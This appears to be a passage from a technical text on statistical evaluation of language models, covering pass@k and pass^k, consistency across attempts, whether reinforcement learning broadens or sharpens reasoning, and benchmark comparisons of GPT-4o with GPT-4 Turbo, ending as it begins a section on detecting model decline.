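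## What does consistency across attempts add to a claim of improvement?

Evaluators repeat attempts mostly to average out noise in the answers, but the repeats also show how often a version gets each question right. Of two versions with the same pass rate, one may have a fair chance of solving each question, while the other always solves most questions and never solves the rest. Consistency, or how much a version's attempts at the same question agree, is as much a property of the model as its pass rate.

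### pass@k, pass^k and agreement

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k are correct. Both are averages over the questions, and with k = 1 both equal the ordinary pass rate. As k grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level and pass^k can only fall or stay level. The distance between them shows how much the results vary from attempt to attempt.

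Evaluators usually make n attempts at each question, with n larger than k, and count the correct ones, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these choices, C(c, k) contain only correct attempts and C(n − c, k) contain only wrong ones, so the estimates for one question are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a version gets 7 of 10 attempts right, there are 210 ways to choose four of them, and 35 of those contain only correct attempts. The estimate of pass^4 is 35/210, or 17%. Only three attempts were wrong, so any four include a correct one and the estimate of pass@4 is 100%.

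The formula above is right on average, but raising the measured pass rate to the power k overstates pass^k. If the version has a 50% chance of passing a question, the true pass^4 is 6.25%. With ten attempts, raising the measured rate to the fourth power gives 10.2% on average, because a lucky count raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it.

Agreement is the share of questions on which two attempts give the same answer, or at least get the same mark. It can be high by chance alone. If two unrelated sets of marks are each 90% correct, they agree on 82% of the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

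κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the attempts agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 if they always agree. For right-or-wrong marks from two runs of the same version, the expected kappa is Var(x)/(p(1 − p)), where x is the pass rate on each question and p is the average pass rate. This is question noise as a share of the total variance. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it equals 1/12 divided by 1/4, or 1/3. A highly consistent model therefore has little answer noise, and nearly all of the uncertainty in its score comes from the choice of questions.

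### Two versions that both pass 70% of attempts

Suppose version A has a 70% chance of solving each question, while version B always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the others.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| pass^4 | 24% | 70% |
| pass@4 | 99% | 70% |
| Two attempts get the same mark | 58% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 1 |

For version A, pass^4 is 0.7⁴ and pass@4 is 1 − 0.3⁴.

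Version A is better for someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a programmer with good automatic tests, because four attempts by version A will almost always include one that works. Voting can help even when there is no way to check the answers. On true-or-false questions, the majority answer from five attempts by version A is right 84% of the time. Extra attempts by version B add cost without improving the results.

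Version B is better for work that nobody checks. If version B handles refunds for a shop, the shop can find out which kinds of request it gets wrong and send those to staff. With version A, any request might fail on any day. The two versions are equally good for single, unchecked answers to a wide mix of questions.

### Where a gain came from

Repeating attempts helps rule out a lucky run, and it also shows which questions produced the gain. Suppose again that the older version always solves 120 of the 200 questions, never solves 40 and has an even chance of solving each of the other 40, for an average of 140. A newer version could average 148 because it now always solves 16 of the uncertain questions ("steadier"), or because it always solves eight questions that the older version never solved ("broader").

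| | Older version | Newer version, steadier | Newer version, broader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 70% | 74% | 74% |
| pass^4 | 61.3% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| pass@4 | 78.8% | 79.3% | 82.8% |

The steadier version is clearly better for anyone who gives the model the same job every day, but someone who already made four attempts at each problem and checked the results would hardly notice the difference.

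A few attempts are not enough to label individual questions with confidence. If a version has an even chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly, it will get about two or three of them right on all four attempts, and it will seem to have mastered those questions.

### The noise in pass^k and pass@k

A gap in pass^k can have a larger standard error than a gap in the pass rate. Suppose an evaluator makes four attempts with version A at each of 200 questions. Each question scores 1 for pass^4 if all four attempts are correct and 0 otherwise. If pass^4 is 24%, its standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76/200), or 3.0 points, while the pass rate from the same 800 attempts has a standard error of 1.6 points. With eight attempts per question, the standard error of pass^4 falls to 1.8 points, because the formula uses all 70 ways of choosing four attempts out of eight.

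To compare two versions, the evaluator can estimate pass^k for each version on each question, subtract one version's estimate from the other's, and apply the paired bootstrap or the permutation test to the differences. Despite the extra noise, this comparison can show some gains more clearly than a comparison of pass rates. With four attempts per question, the steadier version's lead would have a typical z of 3.7 in pass^4 and 2.9 in the pass rate.

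pass@k is fragile when k is large, because it depends on rare successes. If a model solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average, a run of 256 attempts will include a success 57% of the time. Whether the problem counts as solved is then close to a coin flip.

### Consistently wrong

Agreement between attempts does not prove that the answers are right. Repeating the attempts also does not remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Contamination can even make a model look more consistent, because a model tends to repeat a memorised answer on every attempt.

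*GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* (Benito, Isla-Jover and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on 176 multiple-choice questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take before specialist training. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked "Are you sure?" after each answer. The second answer was not an independent attempt, because the first was still in the chat.

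| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 158 | 163 |
| Right answers kept | 158 | 162 |
| Wrong at first | 18 | 13 |
| Wrong answers kept | 14 | 8 |
| Same answer both times | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With four options per question, chance agreement is about 25%, so GPT-4o's kappa is (0.977 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.97. Yet GPT-4o stood by 14 of its 18 wrong answers. It changed only ten answers, nine of which had been wrong, and four of those became right. A user who relied on the follow-up question to catch mistakes would still have missed most of them.

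The high agreement is also weak evidence of which model is better. On the first answers, o1 got five more of the 176 questions right than GPT-4o, and the unpaired p-value for that gap is about 0.35. A different set of examination questions could easily have put GPT-4o ahead, no matter how consistently both models answer this set.

### Are newer agents more consistent?

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline. A second model plays the customer, and the grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state and whether the customer received the necessary information. On the 115 shop tasks, GPT-4o had a pass rate of 61% but a pass^8 below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had had the same chance of passing every task, and 61% if it had either always passed or always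 failed each task. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from differently worded conversations, which a real shop would also face.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the pass rate to separate consistency from average success. For k = 4, the ratio would be 0.34 for version A and 1 for version B.

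*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of agents across generations. Researchers at Princeton ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Over two years of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

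"Reliability" in this study is the average of three scores, for consistency, robustness to rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Stated confidence became noticeably more accurate in recent models, but consistency in whether agents succeeded or failed improved little. Across runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and the number of tokens they used varied widely.

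Real progress on hard tasks can lower the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use. They score a task with success rate p as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an old version never solves a task and a new one solves it half the time, the new version is better, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher, since a model that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. pass^k doesn't have this problem, because it never falls when a version's chance of success rises on some tasks and stays the same on the others.

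With only 26 tasks and five runs on τ-bench, the standard error of pass^5 can be as large as 10 points, so a moderate gain or loss could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also used a single harness for each benchmark. GAIA's larger set of tasks gives better support for the claim that reliability has lagged behind accuracy.

*ReasonBENCH*, a suite for repeated tests of reasoning models, found that across six benchmarks, larger models were both better and more stable than smaller ones from the same family. This is more hopeful than the Princeton study's result, but both can be true because the studies used different tasks and measures of variability. The two results do not establish a general rule that newer or larger models are either more or less consistent.

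Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that point, and harder benchmarks keep appearing. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, because someone who asks for ideas several times wants different ones.

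### Agreement as a sign of a correct answer

Repeated attempts can help users decide which answers to trust. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs of a question, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more.

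Difficulty explains much of this gap, because models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate on easy questions. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness weakened but remained significant for three of the four models. It disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four.

A user who doesn't know which questions are easy can still benefit from checking whether repeated runs agree. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B answered only if three runs agreed, their accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points, to 87% or 88%, but each left around 40% to 45% of the questions unanswered. The same rule raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only about one point. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by only 0 to 2 points, because a wrong early step often led a model to the same wrong answer each time. Claude was consistent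 on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. A newer version may therefore make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to detect.

On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct. For example, the grader rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". If a strong model always gives the same "wrong" answer to a question, it is worth checking the benchmark for a mistake.

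Agreement measured over a few runs is noisy. Mehta bounds how far the measured share of runs giving the most common answer can be from the true share. At 95% confidence, the bound is 78 percentage points for three runs, which is too wide to be useful, and 43 for ten. The bound is conservative, but even the ordinary standard error of such a share can be 16 points with ten runs. Filtering can therefore work well on average over many questions even when it gives little information about any single one.

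### Does reinforcement learning add ability or consistency?

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to correct ones. Pass rates usually rise, but researchers disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems it couldn't solve before or only solves the same ones more consistently. This is the difference between the "broader" and "steadier" versions above.

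*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the dispute its current form. It tested base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at k = 128.

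Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average pass rate rises from 6% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones. On AIME'24, the base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. But distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k they plotted.

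One reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may reach it through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a second model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model beat the base model on AIME'24 and AIME'25 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

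This weakens the case against reinforcement learning on AIME but isn't conclusive. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model, which can make mistakes, although the researchers had it check each solution several times. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves and found that, for most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. They saw the same crossover in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

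A controlled experiment suggests that both sides can be right, depending on the problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on such problems but not pass@128. When the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, it raised pass@128 on problems with more than 10 operations. The result may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text.

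There is also no sharp line between becoming more consistent and becoming able to solve more problems, because greater consistency on single steps can let a model solve whole problems that it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed in about 8% of attempts.

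A model can also become able to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training. Some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Much of the damage came late, between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training data, when average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

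Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to training on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds in one of eight attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily lower pass@256.

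Some of the reported changes in pass@k are too small to interpret. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), a 1-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on grade-school mathematics rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training, a net gain of three problems out of 128. Even if the model still solved every problem it had solved before, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. Chen and colleagues' method raised pass@256 on AIME'25 from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is also a net gain of three problems.

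*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, calls the debate unresolved but describes an emerging middle position that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it can already solve, and may add new abilities on problems just beyond that range. The later experiments fit this view, but all of those described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

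A higher pass@1 after such training is a real improvement for people who make one attempt, whatever its source, but people who make many attempts and check them may be worse off. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends that developers also report which problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot.

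## Did GPT-4o improve on GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as the successor to GPT-4. Whether it was an improvement depends on the skill tested. It also depends on which versions are compared, because OpenAI released several models under each name.

### Seven versions under two names

The original GPT-4 came out in March 2023. OpenAI then released a faster model, GPT-4 Turbo, as two previews (gpt-4-1106-preview in November 2023 and gpt-4-0125-preview in January 2024) and a finished version (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 in April 2024). GPT-4o had three dated versions in 2024, from May, August and November.

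OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a library of testing code, includes a table of the company's own results, in percent, for all of these versions except the original GPT-4.

| Version | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | SimpleQA | HumanEval | DROP | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | 64.3 | 42.5 | 84.7 | – | 83.7 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | 64.5 | 41.4 | 85.4 | – | 86.6 | 81.5 | 85.1 |
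| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 73.4 | 49.3 | 86.7 | 24.2 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 76.6 | 49.9 | 87.2 | 39.0 | 91.0 | 83.7 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75.9 | 53.1 | 88.7 | 40.1 | 90.2 | 79.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 85.7 | 38.8 | 90.2 | 81.5 | 90.3 |

SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. DROP, the reading test, gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one.

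Much of the progress between November 2023 and May 2024 came before GPT-4o. On MATH, the first GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher than the November preview of GPT-4 Turbo, but the April version of GPT-4 Turbo had already gained 9.1 of those points. On GPQA, the April version had gained 6.8 of the 7.4 points. A researcher who uses the November preview as "GPT-4" will therefore credit GPT-4o with gains that the April version already had.

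### GPT-4 Turbo of April against GPT-4o of May

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), says that the model matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code. It also claims significant improvement on text in other languages and better understanding of images and audio, at twice the speed and half the price. So we should expect small gaps between the April and May versions on English benchmarks.

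To judge whether a gap exceeds chance, we need the number of questions and attempts, which OpenAI's table doesn't give. But some of the scores rule out a single attempt per question. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a version that tried each one once could score 87.8% (144 right) or 88.4% (145 right), but not 88.2%. If both versions made the same number of attempts at each problem, the smallest number that could produce both 88.2% and 91.0% is five. The same calculation for the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond also gives at least five. (Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a test from the UK AI Security Institute that builds on OpenAI's code, uses this Diamond subset.)

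For the other benchmarks, we can turn the question around and ask how many questions a gap would need in order to be significant. With one attempt each, Wang's rule for paired gaps gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / gap²

| Benchmark | Gap (points) | Questions needed | Questions in the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.5 | about 17,400 | about 14,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.6 | about 26,700 | 198 |
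| MATH | +3.2 | about 700 | 5,000 |
| HumanEval | +2.8 | about 460 | 164 |
| MGSM | +0.3 | about 39,000 | 2,500 |
| DROP | −2.3 | about 930 | 9,622 |
| SimpleQA | +14.8 | about 40 | about 4,300 |

The gains on MATH and SimpleQA are larger than chance would plausibly produce. Even the unpaired formula only doubles the number of questions needed, and OpenAI could have reached the same conclusion with a modest random sample of each benchmark.

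The gaps on MMLU, GPQA and MGSM could easily be due to chance. This is true of the GPQA gain even with repeated attempts, because the choice of 198 questions alone probably adds more than 0.6 points of noise. For comparison, Inspect Evals reports standard errors of 1.8 to 3.4 points for single runs of three 2025 models on the same questions.

HumanEval is a borderline case. If OpenAI made five attempts per problem, and question noise in the gap was half as large as answer noise for a single attempt (as in the earlier estimates for current benchmarks), the standard error of the gap would be 1.4 points and the p-value about 0.05. That is weak evidence when there are seven gaps, because even if the versions were equally good at everything, at least one of seven independent comparisons would come out significant about 30% of the time.

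GPT-4o's loss on DROP is probably real, but it is less certain than it would be if all 9,622 questions were independent. Many of them share a passage, and for a single score Miller's correction reduced them to the equivalent of only about 1,000 independent questions. On the other hand, pairing cancels some of the variation in passage difficulty, and marks with partial credit vary less than the formula assumes. OpenAI considers DROP and MGSM saturated for its newer models and reports them only for completeness.

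These results mostly agree with the launch announcement. The main exception is SimpleQA, where GPT-4o answered far more factual questions correctly than GPT-4 Turbo, although OpenAI had claimed only that it matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text.

The size of the gaps also depends on the system message, a standing instruction that developers can put before the user's question. The scores above come from tests with the message "You are a helpful assistant." OpenAI also ran the tests with a longer message telling the model that it was ChatGPT and giving a date. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of the April 2024 table, in which GPT-4 Turbo's scores with the two messages differ by at most 1.2 points. The difference was larger for GPT-4o, which joined the table in May. It scored 53.6% on GPQA with the ChatGPT message and 49.9% with the shorter one.

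When both versions are given the ChatGPT system message, GPT-4o's lead grows from 0.6 to 4.5 points on GPQA and from 0.5 to 2.2 points on MMLU. The MMLU gap would be significant with only about 860 questions. The GPQA gap would have a p-value of about 0.03 under the same assumptions as for HumanEval. So GPT-4o looks somewhat better than GPT-4 on these tests with the ChatGPT message, but no better with the other system message.

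### The fall in November 2024

The November version of GPT-4o scored lower than the August version on several tests. MATH fell from 75.9% to 68.5%, GPQA from 53.1% to 46.0% and MMLU from 88.7% to 85.7%. HumanEval stayed at 90.2%, and DROP rose by 1.7 points.

The three drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The drop on MMLU would be significant with fewer than 500 questions. The drop on GPQA would be barely significant with one attempt per question, and with five attempts its p-value would be about 0.001.

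The MATH scores are harder to compare because OpenAI may have tested the two versions on different questions. OpenAI notes that it switched to MATH-500, a 500-question version of the test, for models "on or after o1". It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, so it's unclear which test it used for the November GPT-4o. *Reasoning with Sampling* describes MATH-500 as a random selection from the MATH test questions, so a switch shouldn't shift the expected score much, but it would add noise. If the November score comes from a single attempt at each of 500 questions, the 7.4-point gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the p-value is still below 0.001.

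Whether GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 Turbo can depend on which version of GPT-4o is tested. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo, the May version was 3.2 points ahead on MATH and the November version was 4.9 points behind. The November version was also behind on MMLU, GPQA and DROP, though the GPQA difference was not significant. It kept nearly all of the May version's gain on SimpleQA.

### Questions gained and lost

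*EUREKA*, a Microsoft Research study (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), counted how often a newer version did better or worse than its predecessor on the same question. It compared the May version of GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo on images and with the November 2023 preview on text.

The image test was MMMU, with 900 questions on academic subjects. GPT-4o scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, a net gain of about four questions. Under Wang's rule, the gap would have to be about 3 points to be significant. In every discipline, GPT-4o corrected GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes and made new ones at similar rates.

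For someone whose software already works with GPT-4 Turbo, this is not the same as no change. Balachandran and colleagues point out that users learn which tasks they can trust a model with, and that a new error in one component can damage a larger system even if the component has improved on average. But the new version may still be able to solve some of the lost questions. When the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo three times on 150 of the MMMU questions, the outcome varied on 10.7% of them, which means that two runs of the same version would disagree on about 7%.

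GPT-4o's gains were clearer on the text tests, but these compared it with an older model. IFEval has 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words or answering in a particular format. On a sample of 150, GPT-4o followed all the instructions 84.2% of the time, averaged over three runs, and the November preview 78.7%. That gap is about four standard errors if we count only the variation between runs.

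GPT-4o's gain on IFEval was uneven. It succeeded where the preview had failed in 37.9% of cases involving punctuation. But it did worse on instructions about the answer's structure, and it failed some cases involving length or capital letters that the preview had passed. An application that depends on a particular output format could have got worse after switching to GPT-4o, despite its higher score.

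In Kitab, a test of factual knowledge, models have to list books, such as all the books by Toni Morrison published between 1970 and 1980. The table shows results for queries with one condition besides the author, when the models had to rely on memory.

| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed books that don't exist or are by someone else | 24.5% | 20.6% |
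| Listed books that meet the condition | 47.0% | 53.7% |
| Correct books that the model included | 23.3% | 20.3% |
| Lists that were entirely right | 2.1% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o's lists contained fewer mistakes than GPT-4's but also missed more of the correct books. Its lists were at least 10 percentage points less complete on 20.1% of queries and at least 10 points more complete on 11.5%. When the prompt included all of the author's books, completeness was 69.2% for both versions, and the share of listed books that met the condition rose from 75.2% to 84.7%. This suggests that GPT-4o's lists were less complete because it recalled fewer titles rather than because it was worse at applying the condition.

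The Kitab gaps are much larger than the noise between runs. When the researchers repeated their larger tests, including Kitab, the overall results changed by less than half a point. That supports claim 2 (the same questions). But the thousands of queries cover only about 600 authors, so the noise for claim 3 (fresh questions, with new authors) is larger.

GPT-4o's accuracy also fell less as texts grew longer. On FlenQA, where a model has to combine two facts from a text of up to 3,000 tokens, it fell by 8.5 points, compared with 13.7 points for the preview.

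### Did GPT-4o answer more consistently?

Balachandran and colleagues also ran each model three times on samples of 150 questions, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The table shows how often a version's three runs did not all have the same outcome.

| Test | GPT-4 version | Outcomes varied, GPT-4 version | Outcomes varied, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Turbo, April 2024 | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| Geometric reasoning | Turbo, April 2024 | 19.3% | 16.7% |
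| IFEval | Turbo preview, November 2023 | 9.3% | 5.3% |

On MMMU, the outcomes varied on 16 questions for GPT-4 Turbo and on 2 for GPT-4o. If we treat the two samples as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The other two differences, 29 against 25 questions and 14 against 8, could be due to chance.

GPT-4o may have been so much steadier on MMMU because its answers there were shorter. Most MMMU questions require only a letter, but in the geometry test the model had to list objects in order of height or depth. As with reasoning models, longer answers leave more room for near-ties. GPT-4 Vision Preview, an earlier model that accepted images, showed the opposite pattern, varying on 21.3% of the MMMU questions but only 5.3% of the geometry questions.

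An average score can hide this variation. Over the three runs, GPT-4o's outcome changed on one in six questions in the geometry sample, but its score had a standard error of only 0.8 points because gains and losses on individual questions offset each other.

Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, found hardly any difference in consistency between GPT-4 and GPT-4o at a higher temperature, 0.6. They asked both models 150 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and measured consistency as the variance of the five options' shares of the answers. This variance is 0.2 if a model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all five equally often.

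GPT-4 scored 0.182 and GPT-4o scored 0.186 (p = 0.36). These scores mean that two attempts at the same question gave the same answer about 92% of the time for GPT-4 and 94% for GPT-4o. Each model gave the same answer all ten times on about a quarter of the questions it got wrong.

The ten attempts were not independent, however. From the second attempt on, the researchers listed the model's previous answers in the prompt to provoke more variation. The figures therefore measure how firmly the models kept to an answer after seeing their earlier ones, which may differ from how consistently they would answer in separate conversations.

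Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o 24 textbook problems that ask how many participants a study needs. They ran the test twice, using a new conversation for each attempt. The two answers to a problem differed by an average of 2.5% for GPT-4 and 0.8% for GPT-4o, but the difference between the models was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). More than half of GPT-4's average came from one problem with a correct answer of 19, which GPT-4 answered with 17 in the first round and 24 in the second.

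GPT-4o was also more accurate on these problems. Its average error was 3.1% in the first round and 2.8% in the second, compared with 4.1% and 5.1% for GPT-4. Sebo and Wang report p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 for these differences. A cruder test, which counts only which model came closer on each problem, gives similar evidence in the first round (GPT-4o won 10 to 1, p = 0.01) and weaker evidence in the second (9 to 2, p = 0.07). Sebo and Wang used the ChatGPT website, testing GPT-4 in January 2025 and GPT-4o in April, so the result applies to the products at those times and may not hold for the dated versions in OpenAI's table.

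### Two medical examinations

By far the largest gain in these studies was on an examination for surgeons in Japan. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Surgical Training by Assessing GPT-4 and GPT-4o* (Maruyama, Toyama and colleagues, 2025) used 297 multiple-choice questions in Japanese from 2021 to 2023. Its "GPT-4" is the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, and its GPT-4o is the May version. In OpenAI's table, these two models score almost the same on MMLU.

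Given only the text of the questions, GPT-4 Turbo answered 164 correctly (55%) and GPT-4o answered 225 correctly (76%). McNemar's test gave a p-value below 0.001. The models answered each question only once, but the gap of 20.5 points is more than five standard errors even by the unpaired formula, far too large to be due to chance.

The results within each branch of surgery are less certain. GPT-4o answered 94 of the 134 digestive surgery questions correctly, against 56 for GPT-4 Turbo. The scores were 22 and 21 out of 30 on paediatric surgery, and 19 and 17 out of 30 on thoracic surgery. A real gain of 10 percentage points could easily go undetected with only 30 questions.

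The examination also provides a small test of OpenAI's claim about images. Of the 297 questions, 104 came with pictures such as scans. Adding the pictures raised the number of these questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from 64 to 70, and the number for GPT-4 Turbo from 46 to 47. Neither increase was significant, and GPT-4o was already 18 questions ahead without the pictures, so better image recognition can't explain most of its lead.

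The psychiatry study found a much smaller gap. On the first attempt, GPT-4 answered 126 of the 150 questions correctly (84.0%) and GPT-4o answered 131 (87.3%). Hanss and colleagues report p = 0.51 from an unpaired test and conclude that the models performed equally well. But 150 questions are too few to establish that, since Wang's rule gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −2 to +9 points.

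The gap in the surgical examination is 17 points larger than the one in psychiatry, a difference of about three standard errors even with the unpaired formula. Language is one possible reason, since the psychiatry questions were in English and OpenAI had claimed improvement mainly in other languages. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points on the multilingual test MGSM, which seems to contradict this explanation. But Balachandran and colleagues note that MGSM was close to saturation and that its answers are just numbers, so it is a weak test of how well a model handles a language.

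GPT-4o may also have stored more facts, as its gain on SimpleQA suggests. More recent training data can't be the reason, because GPT-4 Turbo's data ran to December 2023 and GPT-4o's only to October 2023, according to Maruyama and colleagues.

Another possible reason is that GPT-4 had less room for improvement in psychiatry. On the surgical questions, GPT-4o made 72 errors where GPT-4 Turbo had made 133, a reduction of 46%. The same reduction in psychiatry would have cut GPT-4's 24 errors to 13, for a score of 137. GPT-4o scored 131, with a standard error of about four questions for the gap, so the results don't rule out that it removed a similar share of errors in both subjects. GPT-4 may have scored high partly because the psychiatry questions had been online since 2020 and could have been in its training data. Hanss and colleagues don't give the exact versions they tested, so their "GPT-4"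 may not be the model tested on the surgical questions.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving both dated versions the same surgical questions in Japanese and English. If GPT-4o's lead shrank to a few points in English, most of the gain would be in handling Japanese. If the lead stayed near 20 points, GPT-4o would have improved in its knowledge of surgery, or at least in answering exam questions about it.

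## How can one tell whether a model has got worse?

The calculations for a gain also work for a loss. For example, they show that the fall between the August and November versions of GPT-4o was unlikely to be due to chance. But many complaints of decline are about services such as ChatGPT, whose owners can change the model, the settings or the surrounding software without changing the name. By the time users complain, evaluators outside the company may be unable to run the old version and have to rely on answers saved earlier.

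### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In the best-known study of such changes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI still offered both versions as dated snapshots. The first draft of the paper covered four tasks, and on three of them GPT-4's results changed a great deal:

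| Task | Questions | What the score counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 500 | Right answers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code that ran and passed the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers instead of refusals | 21.0% | 5.0% |

GPT-4 gained about 2 points on the fourth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles. Wang's rule gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that gain. GPT-4's fall of 95 points on 500 questions, by contrast, can't be due to chance. GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8% on the same questions.

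In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse, though many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

### A lost ability or a changed habit?

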